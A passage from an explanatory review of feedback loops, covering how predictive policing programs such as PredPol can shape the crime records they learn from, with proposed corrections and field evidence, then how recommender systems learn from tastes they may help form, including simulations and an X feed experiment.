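So nothing pulls the share towards the correct value of one half. Chance still moves it up and down, but each new record moves it less than the one before, and it eventually settles. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced this kind of urn in 1923 as a simple model of contagious disease. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) explains that the share converges to a random draw from a beta distribution, one of a family of probability curves over the range from 0 to 1. In the policing version, the two starting counts determine which curve applies.

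If each area starts with one record, every long-run split is equally likely, including 95% to 5%. If A starts with 90 records and B with 10, A's long-run share will probably be within about 6 percentage points of 90%. The crime rate affects only how fast the share settles. An officer who tossed a fair coin every morning to choose which area to patrol would learn that the areas were alike, because both would produce records at the same pace.

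### When one area has slightly more crime

Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B finds one 11% of the time. If the two areas have equal records, the next record belongs to A with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.11), or 47.6%. If A already has 90% of the records, that probability is 89.1%. A's share of new records is always a little below its share of existing records.

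Ensign and colleagues prove where this leads with a theorem from Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*. The theorem uses a drift function, f(x), which gives the average direction in which the share moves from any point x. A find in A moves the share up in proportion to 1 − x, and a find in B moves it down in proportion to x. Multiplying each by its probability gives

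f(x) = 0.10x(1 − x) − 0.11(1 − x)x = −0.01x(1 − x)

The drift is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so the share must end at one of these. It can't stay near 1, because the drift leads away from 1 once B has any records, and near 0 the drift leads back to 0. In the long run, B therefore receives all the patrols, although it has only 52.4% of the crime.

However, the long-run result can take extremely long to appear, because A's total grows, on average, in proportion to B's total raised to the power 10/11. If both areas start with 10 records, B's total must grow by a factor of 9¹¹, about 31 billion, before B receives 90% of the patrols. One officer making one visit a day would need billions of years. Over any realistic period, these two areas would behave much like two areas with equal crime rates, and the split would depend on the starting data and luck. The drift toward B matters in practice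 when crime rates differ more, or when the program drops old records so that recent ones count for more.

Whether sending every patrol to B is a mistake also depends on the aim. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of the police to match its share of the crime. They justify this with a case where there are exactly enough officers to stop all the crime. A department that only wanted its one officer to find as many crimes as possible would send that officer to B every day. But its records would then give the false impression that A had no crime worth patrolling for, and no officer would be there to notice if A came to have more crime than B.

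### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with figures for Oakland, California, from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's earlier study of how PredPol might direct drug policing. The two areas with the most incidents in police records had 609 and 379. Actual drug use, estimated from public health data, was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should receive 3.69/(3.69 + 2.82) of the patrols, or 56.7%.

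The urn began with 609 balls of one colour and 379 of the other, which gave the first area 61.6% of the patrols at the start. Each visit added balls at the estimated rate of drug use for the area. Every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate the limited period of records that PredPol trains on. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, the first area's share drifted to 100%. The result was similar when no balls disappeared.

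A second comparison compared the same top area with one picked at random, which had 7 recorded drug incidents. The police had recorded 87 times as many in the top area, but estimated drug use there was only 1.6 times as high. The correct share for the top area was 61.0%, and the urn again ended at 100%.

Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol's own model in 300 runs of a year each, retraining it on the latest 180 days of records and choosing an area each day in proportion to the predicted rates. The patrol shares varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value. This supports the claim that the model can't recover the true rates from such records, but it is weaker support for the claim that one area's share of patrols rises steadily to 100%.

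### Adding residents' reports

Drug offences are close to the worst case for this kind of loop because they seldom have a victim who calls the police. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which describes a field experiment in Pittsburgh, makes this point in explaining its choice of data. Officers have more discretion over whether to enforce drug laws, while records of serious violence depend less on whether an officer was nearby. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), PredPol's makers have said that they use neither drug offences nor arrests.

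The urn can include reports from residents, which arrive from both areas every day wherever the officer goes. Let w be the weight that the program gives to reports and 1 − w the weight it gives to discoveries, and suppose for now that both occur at the true crime rates, λ_A and λ_B. On an average day:

- A gains wλ_A from reports and (1 − w)λ_A·x from discoveries;
- B gains wλ_B from reports and (1 − w)λ_B·(1 − x) from discoveries.

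The share stops moving when A's part of these gains equals x, the part it already has. Setting the two equal gives a quadratic equation:

(1 − w)(λ_A − λ_B)x² + [w(λ_A + λ_B) − (1 − w)(λ_A − λ_B)]x − wλ_A = 0

With the drug-use rates for Oakland's two busiest areas, the equation has these solutions:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols in the busier area |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
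| 10% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 65.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 100% | 56.7% (correct) |

Even a small weight on reports keeps the officer from abandoning the quieter area, because residents there keep filing reports when no patrol is present. The starting counts also stop mattering in the long run. Some error remains at every weight below 100%, because discoveries still come disproportionately from the area with more patrols. Ensign and colleagues simulated equal weights and found that the urn came closer to the correct share but still missed it.

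They stress that the error survives, and the mathematics supports this, but its size also matters. With equal weights, the busier area's share of patrols is about 3 percentage points too high, which is probably a smaller error than many others in a police forecast. But this calculation assumes that residents of both areas are equally likely to report crime.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

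The discovery loop has a fairly simple remedy if the department knows how often it patrolled each area. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, and a visit to either finds an incident one time in ten. An officer who spends 900 days in A and 100 in B will record about 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. This nine-to-one ratio matches the division of patrols, so the department can't use it to judge how crime differs between the two areas.

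Ensign and colleagues correct the log by keeping each discovered incident with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. The department keeps 10% of the 90 incidents from A and 90% of the 10 from B, so the corrected log has 9 from each area.

In the urn, this means drawing a second ball after each find and adding a new one only if the two colours differ. The probability of adding a record for A is now x·λ_A·(1 − x), and for B it is (1 − x)·λ_B·x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so their ratio is λ_A to λ_B. New records therefore arrive in proportion to crime, whatever the current split of patrols, and gradually outweigh misleading initial records.

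Discarding 82 of 100 records is wasteful. The department could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by its share of patrols, so that 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both give 100. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. The estimate for B, the neglected area, still rests on only 10 incidents, though. Chance could easily have made that 7 or 13, which would change the estimate to 70 or 130. The method also requires some patrols everywhere, because an area that no officer visits has no records to weight.

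Reports from residents don't need this discount, because they don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues therefore apply it only to discoveries. They also count reports in full from the area the officer didn't visit, to make up for the discoveries missing there.

With these changes, the Oakland urns settled at the correct shares, both with and without residents' reports. PredPol's simulated forecasts also fluctuated around the correct share, though they were still noisy. The correction works on the data before they reach the program, so a department could use it without seeing the software's code. The department would need to know which records came from patrols and how likely it had been to patrol each place.

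### Deterrence and unequal reporting

The proofs cover two areas and a program that uses only counts. Ensign and colleagues expect the correction to work for more areas, although the much smaller patrol probabilities could cause technical difficulties. Two other assumptions are more serious, because if they are false, a department could apply the correction perfectly and still misplace its patrols.

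One assumption is that patrols deter nothing. Suppose that the frequent patrols in A prevent half the crime there. The officer now finds an incident on 5% of visits to A, or 45 in 900 days, and dividing by 0.9 gives 50. B's corrected figure is still 100. The department would conclude that A has half as much crime as B and move officers out, and the crime they had been preventing could return. Akpinar and colleagues warn of the same problem in systems that use residents' reports, since successful patrols leave residents with less to report. A model without deterrence leaves out crime prevention, which is usually the main purpose of such patrols.

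The other assumption is honest reporting, meaning that records of both kinds follow the true crime rate. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) distinguishes crimes that nobody reports from crimes that are reported but that the police don't record. It cites research on Kensington that found the police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

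Akpinar and colleagues tested how unequal reporting affects a forecast that uses no discovered incidents. They took victimization and reporting rates from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of people who had been victims of a crime in half a year ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share of victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%.

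The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the remaining data. Each day the model picked the 50 kilometre-wide squares where it predicted the most crime. The researchers had generated the crimes with the same kind of model, so conditions for forecasting were close to ideal apart from the missing reports. A version trained on all crimes, reported or not, placed about the right number of hot spots in every district.

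The version trained on reported crimes predicted too few hot spots in some districts and too many in others. In Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, it predicted on average only 20.4% as many hot spots as there really were. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28%, it predicted 126.1% as many. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed at least 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model marked it as a hot spot. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime in each square, produced similar errors.

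No patrols took place in this simulation, so it contains no feedback loop, and none of the error is created demand. The forecast is wrong from the first day and would stay wrong whatever the police did, so correcting for patrol presence can't help. If two areas had equal crime, but victims reported 28% of it in one and 13% in the other, a department that relied on reports alone would send 68% of its patrols to the first area. Its data would include no incidents discovered by patrols, so the correction would have nothing to discount.

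Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate, using the exact rates from which they had built the simulation. This brought the number of hot spots in many districts close to the correct figure, but often put them in the wrong squares. Dividing by one number raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same proportion, so it can't show which squares lost the most reports by chance. Fixing that would take a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas. Real surveys also tend to record where victims live, which may not be where the crime happened.

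The errors did not simply favour rich districts over poor ones. Usaquén is among Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and Kennedy is mostly working and lower class. Akpinar and colleagues think other cities could show a clearer social pattern. Their figures come from a single survey of Bogotá, but similar errors should appear wherever reporting varies enough between neighbourhoods.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) takes a more modest approach and compares each area's reporting pattern with those of areas that otherwise have similar crime records. An unusual pattern gives an auditor a place to look but, according to the paper, does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records. If all the similar areas under-report in the same way, none will stand out.

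Reporting rates can also respond to what the police do, so the feedback loop can return even when a program ignores incidents that police discover. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, particularly in black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed black man. A program that relied on those reports would have recorded a fall in crime. Reforms that win back trust can instead increase reporting. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), which simulates policies for Bolivia, counts crimes suffered and crimes reported separately so that such an increase is not mistaken for a rise in crime.

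## Whether predictive policing loops occur in practice

For a predictive policing program to run away as the urn model does, four things have to be true of a real police department:

1. Officers patrol where the program tells them to.
2. Their patrols add to the crime on record there.
3. Those extra records go back into the program's data.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as residents' reports or a shift in crime, pulls the forecast back.

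None of the studies described here examines all four conditions in a single city. Simulations assume most of them and show what would result, while studies of real departments test one or two at a time.

### What the simulations build in

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac fed police records of drug crime in Oakland into PredPol's published algorithm. According to the news site The Markup, they found that the program would have disproportionately targeted black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. They warned that the crimes police discovered there could then strengthen later predictions. But no officer acted on these predictions, and the study covered only drug crime.

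*A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (Chapman, Grylls and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a loop could start from unbiased data. The simulation placed crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 cells, so every cell was equally risky. Police recorded a fixed share of crimes everywhere, usually 30%, and a larger share in cells where a model like PredPol's predicted more crime. The model retrained on these records each day. The loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the cells had split into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, even though crime was still random. Cells that happened to have a few extra crimes early on had attracted police, who then recorded enough crime to keep the predictions high.

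Chapman and colleagues present this as a bias from the choice of model, but they trace the reinforcement to the patrols. When they ran the model without police reports, it correctly treated the crimes as random background. Hot spots also did not form when police recorded more crime everywhere and patrols added less. The loop was weaker and the results were inconclusive with data resembling police records from Kent, England, which had few crimes per cell. One of the runs that produced hot spots had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten in every cell, which is far more than almost any real city block has.

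*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol's formula with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers to the densest areas on a map of past crimes. The researchers tested one map based on a month of records and another based on a year. They simulated 300 days from January 2019 in eight settings, which combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and residents reporting either none or 40% of crimes.

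On average, PredPol's formula was the most accurate method in seven of the eight settings, meaning that officers discovered the largest share of crimes. It also had the smallest racial gap in police relative to crime in six settings. But its allocations tended to get worse over the 300-day simulation. The table shows the number of settings in which each measure worsened.

| What got worse | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
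|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in average share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crimes discovered | 5 | 6 | 3 |

On the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six settings, so a city that tested these systems for a month might prefer a different one than a city that tested them for a year.

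The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were in the data. Patrols mostly shifted towards black neighbourhoods when the program used only aggravated assaults, and mostly towards white ones when it used all crimes. With all crimes included, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol's formula over-policed, giving them a larger share of police than their share of crime, were white ones such as Mount Vernon and Canton.

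The speed of these simulated loops is weak evidence of how fast real ones would develop. Semsar and colleagues assumed that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of discovering any given crime there, so two officers discover 75% of crimes and three discover about 88%. They chose 50% as a neutral value because they had no reliable estimate. It is probably much too high, since many crimes happen indoors or come to light hours later. They also acknowledge that their simulation leaves out deterrence, treats the city's crime database as a complete list of crimes, and applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood.

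### Whether officers follow the map

Chapman and colleagues assumed that police always go where the program sends them. Real departments have often not followed the program, or have kept too few records to show whether they did.

The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo asked 43 agencies for data on policing in areas where PredPol had made predictions. Only two supplied records of how officers had responded to the predictions, and one set covered just two days. Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, responded to less than 2% of predictions according to the other set, which may have been incomplete. Plainfield officials said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) that they had never used the system to direct patrols. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never shared the predictions with individual officers, and the sheriff's office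 in Boone County, Indiana, used them only for a general sense of where crime was happening.

Plainfield's predictions also almost never matched a reported crime, according to an analysis of about 23,600 of them cited in *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, from the R Street Institute. If officers did ignore the predictions, patrols can't have caused the misses by deterring the predicted crimes, so this looks like ordinary forecast error.

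In Los Angeles, where officers did visit the boxes, an audit by the police department's inspector general found that most visits lasted less than a minute, while a few lasted more than an hour. Law360 Canada reports that the department's two systems for logging this time often recorded very different times. Police spent 41% more time in predicted areas from 2017 to 2018, but most places still received very few visits.

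Predictions may also influence patrols in ways that logs would not record. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the record of a workshop, Elizabeth Joh of the University of California, Davis, describes an officer who concentrates on part of town after seeing many predictions for it. The program has changed where police go, even though the officer is no longer following any particular prediction.

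### What patrols did to the record

Areas with more police generally have more police activity on record. *Essays in the Economics of Crime and Policing*, which uses smartphone data to measure where officers go, finds that differences in police presence predict a large share of the racial gaps in arrests and stops. This finding is a correlation and concerns police presence in general, not patrols chosen by a program.

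The Los Angeles trial did test a program's choices, by giving officers 20 boxes to patrol from PredPol's model on randomly chosen days and 20 from a human analyst on the others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result.

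The trial suggests that the program was no worse than the analysts by this measure, but both could have been part of a feedback loop. Semsar and colleagues point out that the study did not examine how patrols became concentrated over a long period. The program's training data also included records from days when analysts had chosen the boxes, so its effect on the data was mixed with theirs. Chapman and colleagues add that the study used data only on burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles, which are usually reported by victims.

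The Markup compared arrest rates on days with and without predictions in the areas that 11 departments policed and found them about the same. PredPol had claimed that patrols guided by its predictions would deter crime and so reduce arrests, while its critics expected more arrests. The comparison supports neither view, but arrest rates would also have been similar if officers seldom went to the predicted locations.

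*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on how patrols directed by a program in everyday use changed the crime record. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. The program, PredPol, marked 24 boxes on the map in each district for every shift, and officers were supposed to patrol them between calls. On 20 November 2019, the department added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes on which PredPol based the day-shift map, which changed the boxes officers received. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original set of crimes but didn't send them to anyone.

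Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers received with boxes that PredPol had picked in the same way but officers had not received. The comparison adjusts for each box's recent crime and for boxes that appeared on both maps. The table gives the estimated effects of sending a box to officers, per 1,000 boxes, counting each box once per shift.

| Type of record | Change due to patrols | Average in PredPol boxes | Used by the program |
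|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | −2.9 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Traffic incidents | +0.8 | 1.7 | No |

With 24 boxes per district, the fall in serious crime is about one fewer crime per district every two weeks. The margin of error runs from a fall of almost 6 crimes per 1,000 boxes to practically no change. Jabri found no sign that crime had moved to neighbouring boxes, since it also fell across each box and its eight neighbours combined.

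Jabri also compared boxes that barely made the map with boxes that barely missed it, and found a larger fall, of 5.0 crimes per 1,000 boxes. Jabri did not have PredPol's risk scores and had to estimate them with a neural network. The network classified 92% of boxes correctly, and the comparison left out the rest. This makes the second estimate less reliable, but both estimates show a fall.

The increase in calls about shots fired is harder to interpret. The department didn't record where its patrol cars went, so Jabri treats these calls as evidence that officers were visiting the PredPol boxes. Officers may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby. But the estimated increase is about as large as the average number of such calls in the boxes. If the estimate were right, patrols would be responsible for nearly all of these calls,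 which is hard to believe. The increase in traffic incidents could be due to chance, although officers would plausibly record more traffic offences where they spend more time.

Adding the effects on serious crime and shots-fired calls gives a net loss of about 2.3 records per 1,000 boxes from the data the program uses. Created demand was therefore probably negative, meaning that patrolling a box would slightly lower its future risk score rather than start a runaway loop. If the program had used only traffic incidents, patrols would probably have raised the scores of the boxes they visited. Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which types of crime go into the forecast.

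Racial gaps in arrests grew even though serious crime fell. Jabri estimates that without the patrols there would have been 0.41 arrests of white people and 0.99 of black people for serious violent crime per 1,000 boxes. Patrols reduced arrests of white people by 0.34 and arrests of black people by 0.08. The difference in proportional effects is statistically uncertain within the boxes but clearer when the surrounding boxes are included. In traffic incidents, the gap grew because arrests of black people appeared to rise. The effect on arrests for serious property crime did not clearly differ by race.

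These gaps matter for the people affected, but they don't show that a feedback loop occurred. PredPol says its forecasts don't use arrests, so an arrest would affect later forecasts only if it also produced a new crime record of a type the program counts.

### Which records go back into the program

PredPol claims that it doesn't use drug offences, but its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, gave The Markup a weaker assurance. He said that the company tells agencies at the start not to include offences without a clear victim, and that each agency decides how to use the software.

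Some agencies ignored that advice. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences, and many others for drunk driving and traffic offences.

Using only crimes with clear victims may not fully prevent the loop, because patrols can also affect what residents report. In Jabri's study, the program's data included calls about shots fired, and these calls seemed to become more common when officers were nearby.

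The number of extra records also matters. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brantingham altered between 2% and 20% of a crime dataset before fitting a model to it. Adding crimes noticeably affected the model once the additions reached 10%, while a larger share of crimes had to be removed to have a similar effect. A few extra records from one week of patrols might therefore make little difference to a forecast, but in a loop they could build up over many rounds.

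### Whether anything stops the loop

An unchecked loop should increasingly concentrate predictions in places that police already watch closely. The Markup and Gizmodo examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions that Gizmodo had found on an unprotected server, covering 38 American police agencies from 2018 to 2021. For each agency, they compared the 5% of neighbourhoods that had the most predictions to the jurisdiction as a whole. These neighbourhoods had a larger share of black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, and a larger share of low-income households in 27.

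PredPol predicted crime very often in some places, including a neighbourhood of 1,810 people in Jacksonville, Texas, where it made about 19 predictions a day for nearly two years. The company said the predictions were repeated because the police there had set up too many shifts.

The neighbourhoods with the most predictions also had more arrests per resident in all 11 places that supplied detailed arrest data. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could a program that copied it from old police records. MacDonald offered another explanation, that people in these neighbourhoods reported more crime. The Markup's figures cover each area's whole period of use, so they don't show whether predictions were becoming more concentrated. Where officers ignored the predictions, a loop running through the program can't explain the pattern.

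In Jabri's data, which cover about nine months, 1,924 boxes appeared at least once in PredPol's day-shift forecasts based on the original list of crimes. Nearly half appeared on fewer than six shifts, so the program hadn't become stuck on the same places. But about 120 boxes appeared on more than 100 shifts, and these could account for a large share of all the patrols it recommended. This repetition might be the result of a loop or of consistently high crime in those places.

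Residents' reports and deterrence can both weaken a loop. Changes in crime unrelated to patrols can too, but the effect may be temporary. In the Baltimore simulation, racial gaps sometimes narrowed for a while as police attention moved from black neighbourhoods towards white ones. Semsar and colleagues expect that the gaps could grow again in the other direction once patrols concentrate in the new areas.

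Of the 13 police agencies that answered The Markup's questions, 11 had already stopped using the program. West Springfield's police said it predicted problems they already knew about, such as shoplifting at a local shopping centre. A forecast that matches what officers already believe probably changes few patrols and creates little extra demand. But officers' beliefs may come partly from the same incomplete records, so dropping the software won't necessarily correct bias in where they patrol.

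### Use in 2026

Police in Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, after the inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. The company behind it renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, later took over parts of the business. SoundThinking says it did not buy Geolitica's prediction technology or source code.

Police can still buy software that does much the same job. SoundThinking sells ResourceRouter, which produces patrol assignments for each shift and beat, and slides from the National Academies workshop describe it as still in operation. It uses crime incidents, along with other data, to identify high-risk areas, so patrols could influence later assignments by adding incidents to the data or preventing them. SoundThinking nevertheless promotes it as an alternative to predictive policing and says it avoids the older programs'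 biases. Spitler (2026) reports in *Fighting Pre-Crime* that Palantir, a data analysis company, has sold police the latest version of its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint where crime may occur.

It is hard to tell how many departments use such systems. At the workshop, Joh said that their use was growing. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that most organisations avoid the term "predictive policing" and instead use "data analytics", "intelligence-led policing" or "precision policing". A survey that used only the term "predictive policing" could therefore miss many departments.

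The National Academies proceedings also suggest that forecasts could become a standard part of police software. An officer might then see a predicted hot spot on the same screen as emergency calls, camera alerts and reports of gunfire. Researchers would find it even harder to tell which crime records the forecast had helped create, unless the department recorded why each patrol went where it did.

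## Changed preferences: recommenders and the tastes they learn from

Officers can discover crimes only where they patrol, and a recommender can collect clicks only on the items it shows. But clicks also depend on users' tastes, which may change in response to what the recommender has shown them. If those tastes do change, the recommender is learning from preferences it helped to form.

### How a click becomes training data

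*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical recommender, which runs on one of China's largest short-video platforms. When a user needs more videos, the platform narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and gives each one a score. The score combines predictions of how long the user will watch the video and whether they will like or share it. These predictions depend on the video, the time and place, and the user's embedding, a long list of numbers that represents their tastes, estimated from past viewing. The platform then sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to the user's phone.

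A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform uses these responses to update its estimate of the user's tastes. Since every video starts playing automatically, the log records which videos the user rejected as well as which they watched, but not how they would have responded to the millions of videos that scored too low to appear.

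*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) describes two ways a user's tastes affect today's clicks. They do so directly, and also indirectly, because past clicks determined what the site is recommending today. An analyst who ignores the recommendations will mistake the combined effect for taste alone.

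The same problem distorts tests of new recommenders. Engineers often check whether a new system can predict clicks set aside from an existing log. This favours systems that resemble the one in use when the site recorded the clicks, whether or not users would like their recommendations better.

### Three explanations for the same clicks

Suppose a woman watched 5 cooking videos a day in January and 20 a day in June. She may have liked cooking videos all along but seldom come across them until the site began to offer more. Or her tastes may be as broad as before, but the site now offers her cooking videos in place of the football and gardening videos she would have watched just as happily. Or months of cooking videos may have given her an interest in cooking that she didn't have in January.

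The number of videos the site showed her is different from the share of them she watched, which Luo and colleagues call the conversion rate. If the site showed her 10 cooking videos a day in January and 40 in June, and she watched half of them in both months, her taste for cooking videos may not have changed. But we can't tell from the log whether the site found a taste she already had or narrowed its selection, because that depends on how she would have responded to the football and gardening videos it stopped showing.

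If the site showed her 40 cooking videos a day in both months, her conversion rate rose from 12.5% to 50%. That looks more like a changed taste, but the site could also have become better at choosing which cooking videos to show her.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers. It defines a filter bubble as the limited selection that a recommender shows, and an echo chamber as the strengthening or weakening of a user's interest through repeated exposure. These definitions apply as much to cooking videos as to political news, which people often use the terms to discuss.

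### Simulations with fixed tastes and with changing ones

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users whose tastes never changed and who knew most of each item's value to them in advance. Ten new items appeared each round, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. They chose the item with the highest known value after multiplying by n^(−0.8), where n was the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place had a weight of 10^(−0.8), or about 0.16, so a user would choose it over the top item only if its known value was more than six times as high.

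The researchers compared four common types of recommender with one that ordered items at random and an ideal one with complete information about everyone's tastes. When they trained the common types only once, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than under the ideal recommender, but only briefly. When they retrained them every round, the excess overlap kept growing. Users got no corresponding benefit, and those who benefited least from the system tended to be the ones whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

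Users chose mainly from the top of their lists, and the lists depended on earlier choices. Their preferences did not change, but an analyst who saw only the histories could easily conclude that their tastes were converging.

Jiang and colleagues assumed instead that tastes change every time a site shows an item. Let μ be a user's interest in the item. The user clicks with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. Interest then rises by δ after a click and falls by δ if the user doesn't click, so the average change is

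δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

If δ is positive, interest above zero tends to grow and interest below zero tends to fall further. With δ = 0.01, a typical user who starts with a 73% chance of clicking has about an 83% chance after 100 showings and over 99% after 500.

The researchers ran five recommenders on this rule for 5,000 rounds, showing five items per round. One chose items at random, and the other four soon concentrated on the five items for which clicks strengthened interest most. The recommender that knew every item's δ in advance and always picked the highest changed tastes fastest and got the most clicks in the long run. Random recommendations also pushed tastes to extremes, but much more slowly.

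These results follow closely from the assumption about users. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a user's interest has this kind of self-reinforcing drift, a recommender that keeps showing the item can only speed up or slow down the drift. They state that interest in every item runs to an extreme in their simulation. But they drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and a negative δ pulls interest back towards zero, as when people tire of a song. By their own rule, interest should run to an extreme for only about half the items.

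### Diversity under monthly retraining

More recent simulations start from real purchases. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 people to simulate two years of shopping in 1,561 product categories. They retrained each recommender every month. A simulated shopper took a product from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose from a personal list. That list was 40% products popular with everyone, 40% products the shopper bought often and 20% products new to them.

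The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone buys all their products equally often and rises as a few products dominate. At the end of the two years, individual shoppers' coefficients were 11% to 35% lower at higher adoption rates, depending on the recommender, meaning their own purchases were more varied. Across all shoppers, however, purchases usually became more concentrated on a few products.

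Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender. One, LightGCN, recommended only the 20 most popular products and more than doubled the overlap between shoppers' histories. Another, NeuMF, reduced the overlap by up to a third.

The same group's follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), added listening records from the music site Last.fm and measured diversity every month, not only at the end. Individual diversity fell over time in both datasets and at all adoption rates. The researchers conclude that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume and that the earlier gain in individual diversity is an illusion.

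But the adoption rates they tested include zero, where nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused the decline in those runs. The decline presumably comes from the model of the shoppers, who choose many products from their own past purchases and from current bestsellers. The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought five products once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise when they buy some of them again.

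The recommender's effect is the difference between a high-adoption run and a zero-adoption run in the same month. The 2026 results mostly show more diverse individual consumption with the recommender, particularly for music. The simulation therefore gives little evidence that recommenders narrow individual consumption, but it supports the claim that some concentrate demand across a whole site. With one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption.

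Neither of these simulations can show whether recommendations change tastes. The formula for a shopper's own choices uses a product's popularity and the variety of the shopper's past purchases, but it has no term for how much the shopper likes the product. Preferences enter only through the list of frequent purchases. A product that someone bought because the site recommended it can join this list and lead to more purchases. This looks like an acquired taste, but it results from how the list works. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 model also leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the wish for something new.

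### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Researchers who experiment on real users don't have to assume how people respond. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and the default algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added some from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement.

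The researchers paid active users in the United States to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched in either direction with people who stayed on their original feed. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points.

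| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

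All the effects of switching on are statistically significant at the usual 5% level except the last, which narrowly misses it. None of the effects of switching off is significant. Switching on produced a small conservative shift, 0.12 standard deviations, on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or on hostility between supporters of different parties.

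Differences in content may explain the direction of the shift. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts in both of each participant's feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

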